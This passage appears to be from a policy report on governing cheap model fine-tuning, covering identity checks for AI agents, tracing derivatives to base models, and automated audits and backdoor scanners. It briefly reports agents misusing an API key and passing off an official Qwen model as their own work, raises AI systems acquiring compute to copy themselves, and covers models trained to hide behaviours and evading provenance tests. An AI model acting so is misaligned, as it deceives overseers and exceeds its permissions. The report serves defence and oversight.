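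It is less clear who the customer is when an agent opens an account by itself, using an email address and a payment card that someone has given it. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to the contract. Under the Commerce proposal, a customer had to be an individual or an organisation, and providers had to identify anyone with "substantial control" over a customer organisation. Applying the same idea to agents would mean identifying the person who gave the agent its instructions and money. Egan and Heim briefly considered a more worrying case, an AI system that acquires computing power to copy itself, and wanted providers to make sure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. A check that requires a live photograph would force an agent to involve a human at least once, unless it used a stolen or fabricated identity.

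A company that sells agents might also pay for all of its users' training from one account. The fine-tuning service would then know the company but not the person who asked for the model. The Commerce proposal's rules for resellers would fit this case. Each reseller has to identify its own customers, and smaller American resellers may adopt the programme of the cloud provider whose service they resell.

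A delegated credential, a token that records who authorised an agent and limits what it may do, could also help. A user might allow an agent to spend $20 in one week, fine-tune a single named model and keep the result private. The service would reject anything else, and the user could cancel the token without closing the account. These limits work even when an agent ignores its instructions. In Rank and colleagues' tests, an agent misused an OpenAI key to generate training data. A spending limit just large enough for scoring would have reduced how much it could generate.

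An agent identifier lets the service see which agent is making a request. Hugging Face's voluntary agent labels are a weak form of identifier. A stronger one would carry a cryptographic signature from the company that runs the agent, and the service could verify that signature. If many customers' agents started making the same kind of harmful model, the service could alert that company. But someone who runs an open-weight agent at home has no company to sign its requests. A service would have to either refuse unsigned agents, which would exclude many legitimate users, or accept them and lose much of the benefit. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser might also pass for a person.

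### Access for vetted organisations

AI labs already use a stricter form of KYC for some of their own models. They release stronger cyber or biology capabilities only to organisations they have vetted, and give everyone else a more restricted version. A hospital's security team might get a model that looks for ways to break into the hospital's network, while the public version refuses. The lab has to establish that the organisation exists and that its work requires the extra capability. An identity check alone would not show that need, since a criminal could also pass one.

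Fine-tuning services could copy this arrangement. Anyone with a verified account could train a customer-service model, but only a vetted laboratory could train a capable open model on pathogen data. The Commerce proposal would let the department exempt providers from identity checks if they had a good programme for deterring abuse, so a service that tested its customers' models might avoid some of those checks.

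The arrangement works best when the lab keeps the weights and can withdraw access. If a fine-tuning service lets customers download their models, one careless employee at a vetted customer could publish the model, and the vetting would no longer protect anyone. Vetting also gives the lab or service considerable power to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A university department with a compliance office will qualify more easily than an independent security researcher, even if the independent researcher does better work.

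### Objections to identity checks

Cloud companies and business groups opposed the 2024 proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly and burdensome and asked the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order. It preferred to encourage security practices that detect and limit abuse. This is a serious alternative for fine-tuning because a service that tests finished models may catch a harmful one even when its maker has valid identification. But identity checks could stop an expelled customer from returning under a new name, which testing doesn't do.

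Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. A service that stores copies of passports and home addresses becomes a target for thieves, and a journalist or political dissident may have good reason not to give a name. The Commerce proposal would limit access to the records to employees who needed them, and the Bureau dropped a requirement to collect national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome. A service could reduce the risk further by having a specialist company check the document and report only whether the customer passed. Investigators would then have to ask that company for the name. These measures would not fully protect a dissident whose government can demand the records.

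Checks can also exclude honest customers, such as people without the documents a service accepts, or foreigners whose papers its software can't read. The Commerce proposal would require providers to have a procedure for legitimate customers who fail verification, and would allow providers to verify identity without documents. The cost of setting up a system is also harder for small providers to bear, because they have fewer customers to spread it over. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) responded to the proposal for an industry made up mostly of small and medium-sized businesses. The Bureau estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and nearly all of those at the upper end were resellers with no more than 500 employees.

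Some businesses warned the department that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim shared this worry and wanted the United States to agree on common rules with its allies, starting with countries that have many data centres. They thought Washington could use its influence over chip supply to persuade others. That influence is much weaker for cheap fine-tuning, which runs on older chips that are already all over the world.

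Customers can also avoid the checks by training small models on their own hardware. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory, like those used for the deepfake adapters, is more than enough for the model in the thirty-cent job. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for one such card, so most people would have to rent hardware to fine-tune it. Identity checks would be more useful for these larger jobs, and a $2 check would add little to their cost of tens of dollars.

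## Tracing a model to its base

A person who fine-tunes a model at home avoids every identity check, but the model they publish still contains most of its base model. Researchers who can identify that base can find related models without knowing who made them. A model's lineage is the record of which models it descends from.

Lineage matters most when a base model turns out to have a problem. Its developer may discover a flaw after release, or may have to withdraw a training dataset that contained private or illegal material. Every derivative may have the same problem. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models.

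Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 146 public derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, spanning five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model. If IBM had to withdraw a training dataset and wrote only to the makers of those 18, it would miss the other 128 derivatives, or 88% of the total. All 128 descend from two of the 18, so if the maker of either one had left the base-model field empty, IBM's list of derivatives would be missing a whole branch.

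Long chains make such gaps more likely. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of computer-vision models were one step from their original base, compared with 55% of language models. Over 5% of language models were at least five steps away. If uploaders declared nine links out of ten, a chain of five links would be complete 59% of the time.

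### What uploaders declare

Horwitz and colleagues want to map all public models in what they call a Model Atlas, and they started with the base-model tags on Hugging Face. Fewer than 30% of models had a parent listed. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, but nobody knows how many have one that should have been listed. A year later, *modelDNA* (2026) still described Hugging Face's lineage records as "almost entirely on the honor system".

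The two 2025 studies disagree about how many models have a model card, the page that describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% have none. Laufer and colleagues tried to download the card of every model on the hub, 1.86 million in all, and found one for 67%. Their figure is probably better, because the 60% comes from earlier research. But many cards contain little that a person wrote. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

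False declarations seem much rarer than missing ones. *Spanner* (2026) checked 101 declared parents on Hugging Face by comparing the models' weights, and two did not match. In one case, the model had half a billion parameters and its listed parent had a billion. A few other models resembled their listed parent but were closer to a different model, perhaps because the uploader had named a more distant ancestor. The two mismatches give an error rate of 2%, but with so few checks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

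When the tag is missing, the base model's name may appear elsewhere. Many models have a configuration file that names a parent, but *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that people often fill in these files by hand and that software may enter a path that matches no public model. The text of the card may also name the base. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) ignored the tags in 2,055 cases where the base was known and searched the text for model names. The first name in the text was the correct base 54% of the time. This search takes almost no effort, but the uploaders in this test had declared a base, so their cards were probably better than average.

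Declared lineage is already useful for checking licences. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parents and their derivatives and found that 15% differed. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Gemma, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. A change of licence isn't always a breach, but a developer could use a list of these changes to decide which derivatives to investigate.

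A tag can also remain after the model it names is deleted. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the hub, including Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5. Someone could still use the tags to list a deleted model's declared derivatives, but they would need a surviving copy of its weights to check for undeclared ones.

### Comparing weights

If the weights are public, researchers can check a model's lineage without relying on its uploader. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently. The test relies on the fact that fine-tuning leaves a model's internal units in the same order as in its base, while unrelated models have theirs in different orders. This shared order also makes merging possible.

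The test takes one layer from each model and pairs each unit in the first with a similar unit in the second, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairs should be in random order. A rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

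r = 1 − 6 × Σ(mᵢ − i)² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and mᵢ is the position of the unit paired with unit i. Suppose a layer has five units, and they pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The last two units are each one place out, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With five units this is weak evidence, because a random order would do at least as well one time in 24. But a layer in Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, and a high correlation across that many is practically impossible by chance. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

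Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 2, which make 210 pairs. In all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. For unrelated pairs, the values were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be. Two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starting points also came out as unrelated, so shared training data alone does not produce a low p-value.

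Llemma, one of the related models, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used for Llama 2. That exceeds the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider, which is a third of the original compute. A cheap fine-tune changes a model far less, so the test should identify its base easily.

This version assumes that both models have the same design and that nobody has disguised the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues also built a more robust version that works across different designs. It still detected the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it could identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when making a smaller model. Its scores behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but there is no mathematical proof that they always will.

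Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling, because two fine-tunes of the same base are also related. Horwitz and colleagues therefore combined the distance between weights with patterns in how people use the hub. In 99.73% of declared pairs, the parent was uploaded before its derivative, and 99.41% of quantized copies had no derivatives of their own. Their method found the correct parent for 79% of models in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. Always guessing the most common parent would have been right for 15%, 25% and 37%, respectively. The upload dates help only if people publish models in the order they made them.

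Comparing weights requires fairly little data. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but *modelDNA*, also a free tool for checking lineage, reads only 100 to 300 MB of it. Even if all three million public models were that large, reading 200 MB of each would mean downloading 600 TB, which would take about eight weeks on a one-gigabit connection.

These tests do not cover two common kinds of model. An adapter published by itself, like most of Qwen's declared derivatives, includes no copy of the base's weights to compare, but its maker has a good reason to name the base because nobody else can use the adapter without it. Distilled models are a harder problem because Zhu and colleagues' test correctly treats a student trained from scratch as independent of its teacher, even though the student may have learned the teacher's faults.

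### Comparing answers

An outsider can't compare the weights of a model that is available only through a company's interface. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) instead tests whether the model's outputs match those of a possible parent more often than they match those of unrelated models.

They send the same short random prompts to every model and record only the next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would complete in the same way. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which two models give the same token. The unrelated models serve as controls, and the suspect must agree with the possible parent significantly more than with each of them. For T prompts, the usual statistic for comparing two shares is:

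z = (μ − μ꜀) / √(2 × p × (1 − p) / T)

where μ꜀ is the suspect's similarity to a control and p is the average of μ and μ꜀. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 42% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 35%. Then z is about 3.2, and a gap that large would appear by chance about six times in 10,000. Because ten comparisons give chance ten opportunities, the method applies a stricter limit than the usual 5%, which for ten controls is 0.5% at its strictest. This suspect passes.

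With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives in two collections totaling over 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. The parents it identified were correct 90–95% of the time. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test picked up slight similarities between unrelated models. When the researchers tested for only one suspected parent, as a developer would in a recall, nearly all the matches were correct.

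The accuracy of the matches depends on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the matches in the more varied collection were correct. Two medical models may resemble each other simply because both use medical language, so the controls need to include some from the same field. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared outputs without controls. By that measure, CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the first Llama, which was trained independently.

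The prompts cost little because each answer is a single token, and Nikolić and colleagues got similar accuracy with about 500 carefully chosen prompts. The main cost for models on a hub is loading and running each one. If that takes a minute on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, checking three million models would cost $150,000.

Newer methods are better in some respects. *Stemma* (2026) needs the base model's probabilities for each possible next token but only ordinary text answers from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of possible ancestors instead of a single name, and the user sets the confidence level for the list including every true ancestor. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact p-values without the suspect's weights,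 but it is costly and needs the original developer's training data, which few developers will share.

Ogawa and colleagues try to establish which model came first. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and its descendants keep some of that improvement. Suppose someone trains a base model on maths problems and then trains the result on translations. The final model predicts both kinds of example better than the base does, but it predicts only translations better than the maths model does, so the maths model is its parent.

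The researchers' main method identified the correct parent 74% of the time in families of seven or nine models when it used the actual training examples. This fell to 56% with similar examples that the models had not seen. The method also needs a list of every fine-tuning task, which an investigator on a public hub would rarely have. A simple measure of the distance between models' weights found every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent.

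| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights and upload dates | Correct parent for 79–85% of models |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers, plus control models | Found 80–90% of derivatives; 90–95% of matches correct |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities and training examples | Correct parent for 74% of models, or 56% with similar examples |

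### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also prepare for tracing before it releases a model. It might give the model a fingerprint by training it to answer a secret prompt with a secret phrase, then later try that prompt on a suspect model. It might also hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the model's weights and check for it later. Some companies watermark generated text as the model picks each word, but this is little use for open-weight models because whoever runs the model controls that step.

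Some fingerprints survive later changes to a model much better than others. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models with adapters on three ordinary datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. This erased one older fingerprint, Chain&Hash, and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable, even though the fine-tuning was not meant to remove them. Merging the marked model with a maths model also quickly erased both. KinGuard's own fingerprint, which the model learns as a body of knowledge instead of a single phrase, stayed close to 100% detectable under all four merging methods tested and held up better under fine-tuning.

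*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks still worked after quantization and that most of its models kept them through fine-tuning on general instructions and medical conversations. These results are encouraging, but both papers tested their own methods. The fine-tuning runs were also short compared with Llemma's 750 billion tokens.

A planted mark has an advantage over comparing answers, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce the secret phrase by accident. But it doesn't help with the millions of models already published without one. The developer may also have to reveal the secret to prove a match, and anyone who learns it could then train the same response into an unrelated model.

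Some researchers look for fingerprints that models already have, so developers don't have to plant any. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several such methods. Two that measure parameter similarity gave clearly weaker matches on some heavily fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method, which is based on how a model processes its input, gave close to perfect matches on all of them. Zhu and colleagues' test also uses parameters but did not weaken on Llemma, probably because it measures how unlikely a match would be between unrelated models instead of using a fixed similarity threshold.

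### Signed records and component lists

Tracing would be unnecessary if each model came with a reliable record of how it was made. Cryptographic signing provides part of that record. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025.

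A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the model is safe. A fraudster can sign a scam model, and a developer can unknowingly sign a flawed one. The link between a key and a real person is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the base model's signature no longer matches. To keep a record of the model's origin, whoever modifies it has to sign a new statement that gives the hashes of the base model, the training data and the result. A component list, often called an AI bill of materials, can hold this information along with the licence and the software used. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing the parts of a program, now have fields for models and datasets. If a dataset is recalled, a hub could search these lists for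 its hash.

The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement may be false. A statement from the fine-tuning service would be more convincing, because the service knows what base model and training file it used. In the thirty-cent job, Hugging Face's own machine trains and uploads the model, so the company could sign such a record automatically at almost no cost. A record written by the agent would be less reliable. In Rank and colleagues' tests, for example, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen model as its own work.

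Horwitz and colleagues doubt that stricter documentation rules would work. They compare such rules to the one that programmers should document their code, which everyone supports but few follow. Automatic records would avoid much of that problem, but people who train models at home could still leave them out, and nearly every model published before the new rules would lack them.

### One false match in a thousand

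Suppose a hub tests all of its roughly three million public models for descent from one flawed base, using a test that wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand. The test will flag about 3,000 unrelated models. If there are 2,000 undeclared derivatives and the test finds 90% of them, it will correctly flag 1,800. About 62% of the 4,800 flagged models will therefore be unrelated to the base.

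If the test wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a hundred, the list would include about 30,000 unrelated models. The test could still be useful to an investigator with five suspect models, who would rarely get a false match, but a hub could not remove models automatically on such evidence. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed derivative, because an honest developer could lose a model or face a legal claim.

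People could check the flagged models. At $30 an hour and ten minutes each, 3,000 checks would cost $15,000, which is reasonable for one serious recall. But checking every model on the hub against the roughly 1,500 prominent base models in Lambert and Brand's list would take 4.5 billion comparisons and produce 4.5 million false matches, more than one per model.

Comparing weights largely avoids this problem because the hub can set a much stricter limit. With a p-value limit of 10⁻¹¹, the chance of at least one false match in 4.5 billion comparisons is about 5%. All 69 related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment would still have met this limit easily. The mathematical guarantee applies only to models with the same design. It depends on how the developer trained the base model, but not on anything the suspect model's maker did. Someone who disguises a derivative can therefore evade the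 test, but cannot raise the rate of false matches between unrelated models.

For public models with full weights, a hub could therefore fill in many of the missing links at a modest cost. It would then know which models descend from a flawed base, but not which still have the flaw. Fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse, and the only way to find out would be to test each model.

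## Auditing thousands of small models

After a hub's operators identify which models descend from a flawed base, someone still has to find out which of them misbehave. Nobody could test 170,000 Qwen derivatives by hand, let alone all three million public models on Hugging Face. An auditor has to choose which models to test and automate most of the testing.

Automated testing is now fairly cheap. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) presents an AI agent that investigates a fine-tuned model and rates its risk. A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1. At that price, auditing every public model on the hub would cost $3 million.

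### Choosing which models to test

The simplest method is to pick models at random. Suppose a share p of the models is bad, meaning that they have whatever fault the auditor is looking for. The chance that n random tests find no bad model is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one bad model needs to test 299 models chosen at random if 1% are bad, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Dividing 3 by the share of bad models gives nearly the same answers. The size of the hub hardly matters, so an auditor learns about as much from 299 tests on a hub of three million models as on one of 170,000.

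Testing a random sample of models helps estimate how many are bad but removes few of them. If 1% of three million models are bad, testing 299 will find about three of the 30,000 bad ones. If all 299 pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1% are bad, but more than 20,000 bad models could still remain. These figures assume a perfect test. Egler and colleagues' best single agent caught 56% of bad models and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones. With that agent, the auditor would need 532 tests instead of 299 and would, on average, flag five good models along with three bad ones.

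Starting with the most downloaded models protects more users per test. About 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, so about 44,000 audits would cover nearly all downloads for $44,000. The auditor also has to run each model, and doing so for ten minutes on an H100 at $3 an hour would raise the total to $66,000. A smaller programme could start with the 2,875 models that account for 49.6% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Many popular models only classify or index text, so an agent that works by asking questions could not audit them.

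This method is good for finding accidental faults, such as weakened refusals in a model that thousands of companies use. It is poor at finding deliberate misuse, because a fraudster needs only one copy of a scam model. The deepfake adapters averaged about 430 downloads each, and a Hugging Face model with that many would probably fall outside the top 1.5% by downloads.

An auditor can also look for signs of risk, such as a highly capable base model, training data about pathogens or a stated purpose that suggests abuse. Suppose 1% of models are bad, and these signs flag 5% of all models, including half of the bad ones. One in ten flagged models is then bad, so testing 29 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad model. But the flagged group still contains 150,000 models and leaves out half of the bad ones.

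Uploaders supply most of these risk signals and can omit or falsify them. Auditors who use them should also test a random sample of unflagged models to find out what the signals miss.

| Method | Models tested | Cost at $1 each | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, if 1% are bad | 299 | $299 | Estimating how common a fault is |
| Random, if 0.1% are bad | 2,995 | $2,995 | The same, for rarer faults |
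| Top 1.5% by downloads | about 44,000 | $44,000 | Accidental faults in widely used models |
| All models marked by risk signals, if 5% are | 150,000 | $150,000 | Misuse that leaves some public trace |
| Every public model | 3 million | $3 million | Faults in unpopular, unmarked models |

### How an auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues designed their agent for a company that runs fine-tuning jobs. The agent receives the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. It can read individual training examples, ask another model to summarise the whole dataset, and ask both versions the same question. It can also write code and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. If something in the data looks suspicious, the agent can adapt the test to check it. It then writes a report and gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and the company decides what score is high enough to block a model.

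The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, all made through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, it caught the harmful models in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The agent needed the training data to work out what to ask. When it could only question the two models, it caught 1.4% of harmful models at the same false-alarm rate. With only the data, it caught 23.1%, and with the data, questions and an adapted test, it caught 47.7%. This reliance on training data is a problem for a hub, which often has a model's weights but not its training file.

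The $1 price also applies to a weaker audit than the headline result suggests, in which an agent reads the data and questions the models. That audit caught only 20.3% of the harmful models. The audit with all the tools costs more, but the paper gives no price for it.

Repeating the audit helped considerably. In one version, ten agents audited the same model, and another read their reports and investigated further before giving a final score. Using only the data and questions, this group caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, while a single agent caught 5.6%, also with no false alarms. The group audit would cost at least $10 per model, or at least $440,000 for the 44,000 most downloaded.

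Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. A company looking for accidental damage would want to know about this, even though the model's maker meant no harm. Another harmless model had learned to write insecure code for teaching. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it classified the model's output as false medical information.

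### Auditing without the training data

An auditor on a public hub usually has to work from the model alone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can do this. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

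The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped less and sometimes made the agent worse. Agents also neglected good tools, never using a simpler version of the text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

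The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who measured success only on the easy group would badly overestimate how many hidden behaviours the agent finds elsewhere. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results include no false-alarm rate.

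Anthropic offers a free tool of this kind called Petri, in which an agent tests a model through many conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores and summarises its behaviour. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures against models that notice they are being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version in their experiment, and giving their auditing agent Petri's summaries lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, and the auditing agent followed those leads instead of exploring for itself.

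Another approach trains models to describe their own learned behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, all from one base. They then trained a single adapter that causes each of these models to describe what it has learned. An auditor can attach the same adapter to any other fine-tune of that base and prompt it for a description. Building the adapter takes a lot of compute, but applying it to thousands of models takes little, so the method suits a base with many derivatives.

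An agent with this adapter succeeded on 59% of the *AuditBench* audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report a best figure of 58.0%, so the advantage may be very small. In a separate test, the adapter was correct 57.8% of the time on nine models whose makers had hidden a harmful purpose from anyone reading the data. It worked much better on large models. Its accuracy on behaviours similar to those in its training was 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but 37.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, the model in the thirty-cent job. The adapter also often describes behaviours that a model does not have.

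| Auditor | What it receives | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues, one agent with all tools | Training data, model before and after | 56.2% | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues, ten agents and a reviewer | The same | 49.4% | None in the test |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | Model | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Model | 58.0% | Not measured |
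| Shenoy and colleagues, on *AuditBench* | Model, plus an adapter made for its base | 59% | High |

These success rates measure different things. Egler and colleagues' agent only had to decide whether a model was harmful, while the other agents had to name the behaviour but were allowed several guesses.

### Scanning adapters without running them

Running and questioning a model takes minutes, so some researchers check only the weights for signs of tampering. They mostly look for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could question such a model for hours and see nothing wrong.

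Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, made a collection of 13,300 adapters, some with backdoors and some without, and trained a classifier to detect the backdoors from the adapters' weights. The classifier was right 98% to 100% of the time on new adapters of the kinds it had trained on. But when the researchers trained it on one kind of backdoor and tested it on another, accuracy was below 65% in 11 of 12 pairings, and in six of them it was exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Training on three kinds and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

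*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a much simpler scanner. It reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, which mainly measure how far the change to the weights is concentrated in a few directions. The idea is that a model learns a backdoor as a simple link from a trigger to a response, so backdoor training should concentrate the change more than ordinary training does. The scanner classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three model families, but the test used the same two types of trigger as the training.

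In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) compared both scanners with their own on types of backdoor that none of the three had been trained on. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scanner scores a random backdoored adapter higher than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Scanner | Accuracy on familiar types | Average AUROC on unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 100% | 0.468 |
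| *PEFTGuard* | 98–100% | 0.840 |
| *Z-PEFT* | 98% | 0.943 |

The comparison may be unfair to the other two scanners. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training *PEFTGuard* after 24 hours, and describe the simpler scanner as using five numbers per adapter, not 20. *Z-PEFT* also did poorly in some tests. Its AUROC was 0.635 on one unseen type and 0.263 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA absent from its training data. An AUROC of 0.263 means that it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than bad ones.

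Speed is the main advantage. *Z-PEFT* processed about 850 adapters in about 27 minutes, or two seconds each, without using a graphics card. At that rate, one machine could scan the roughly 94,000 declared Qwen adapters in a little over two days, not counting downloads. But a scanner trained to find backdoors is not designed to detect a model that openly writes scam messages on request.

For full fine-tunes, an auditor can subtract the base model's weights and examine the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes methods that convert this difference into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the best method placed a word that gave away the hidden behaviour among its top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it. They also trained clean models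 on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections were effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method they tested failed against at least one attempt at evasion.

*CANARY* (2026) looks at the model's internal activity instead. It argues that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples are harmful, the effect can appear in that activity before it appears in the model's answers.

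### When most alarms are false

As with lineage tests, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when bad models are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 models are bad, and a scanner catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 900 of the 1,000 bad models and 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones. Only about 15% of the flagged models are bad. In general, if p is the share of bad models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

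share of flagged models that are bad = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 1% of models are bad and an audit wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, only 15% of the flagged models are bad. If 0.1% are bad, that share falls below 2%. Reducing false alarms raises the share more than catching more bad models does. In the 1% case, catching every bad model would raise it to only 17%, while cutting false alarms to 1% would raise it to 48%.

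An auditor can therefore use a cheap scan to decide which models deserve a more expensive audit. If Egler and colleagues' agent with all its tools audited the 5,850 models flagged by the scan, it would correctly flag about 506 bad models and wrongly flag about 50 good ones, so 91% of the models it flagged would be bad. But the two steps together would miss nearly half of the bad models. These figures also assume that the scanner and the agent make unrelated mistakes, when both might well wrongly flag an unusual but harmless model.

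The published false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look. Egler and colleagues' 1% rate is one false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five harmless models. With all the tools except the one for running code, detection at that rate was 4.2% instead of 56.2%, but the two sets of tools performed almost equally at a 5% false-alarm rate. One or two audits that gave harmless models very high scores probably explain much of the gap. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters per model family, but the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Pitzalis and colleagues set their scanner's cut-off using the number of bad adapters in the test, which an auditor on a hub would not know.

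For now, a flag from one of these tools justifies a closer look but not automatic removal. At 15% accuracy, a hub that deleted every flagged model would delete more than five harmless models for each harmful one.

### Whether a base model's audit covers its derivatives

Testing would take far less work if one audit of a base model covered everything made from it. The audit does cover exact copies, which a hub can identify by comparing file hashes. Quantized copies should behave much like the original, but an auditor would want to test at least a sample of them.

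When a base model has been audited, a bad result is more likely than a good one to hold for its fine-tunes. If the base can help with a dangerous task, its derivatives probably can too. A pass is much weaker evidence about them, because a small training run can weaken refusals or add a behaviour that the base never had. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined a Llama model fine-tuned for computer security. The model kept the internal mechanism that its base used to recognise malicious scripts, but fine-tuning had altered later steps, which could misuse the mechanism's signal. Standard tests missed the resulting failures.

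This suggests auditing the base model once, thoroughly, for its abilities and existing faults, then running a cheaper audit of each derivative to look for changes. Egler and colleagues' agent already looks only for what fine-tuning added and assumes that the original model is harmless. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers of a fine-tuned model and its base on a list of tasks to find where training has introduced bias. It finds that access to the base makes later audits possible, but that ordinary changes are hard to tell from malicious ones.

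If the base audit misses something, an audit that looks only for changes may miss it in every derivative. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. When they added the behaviours after training the introspection adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the base model.

Adapters are also hard to audit because people can combine them. Ten adapters for the same base model can form 45 pairs, and passing each adapter individually doesn't show that every pair is safe. Sun and colleagues cite research in which an adapter's backdoor survived after the adapter was combined with a harmless one.

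### Who could run and pay for audits

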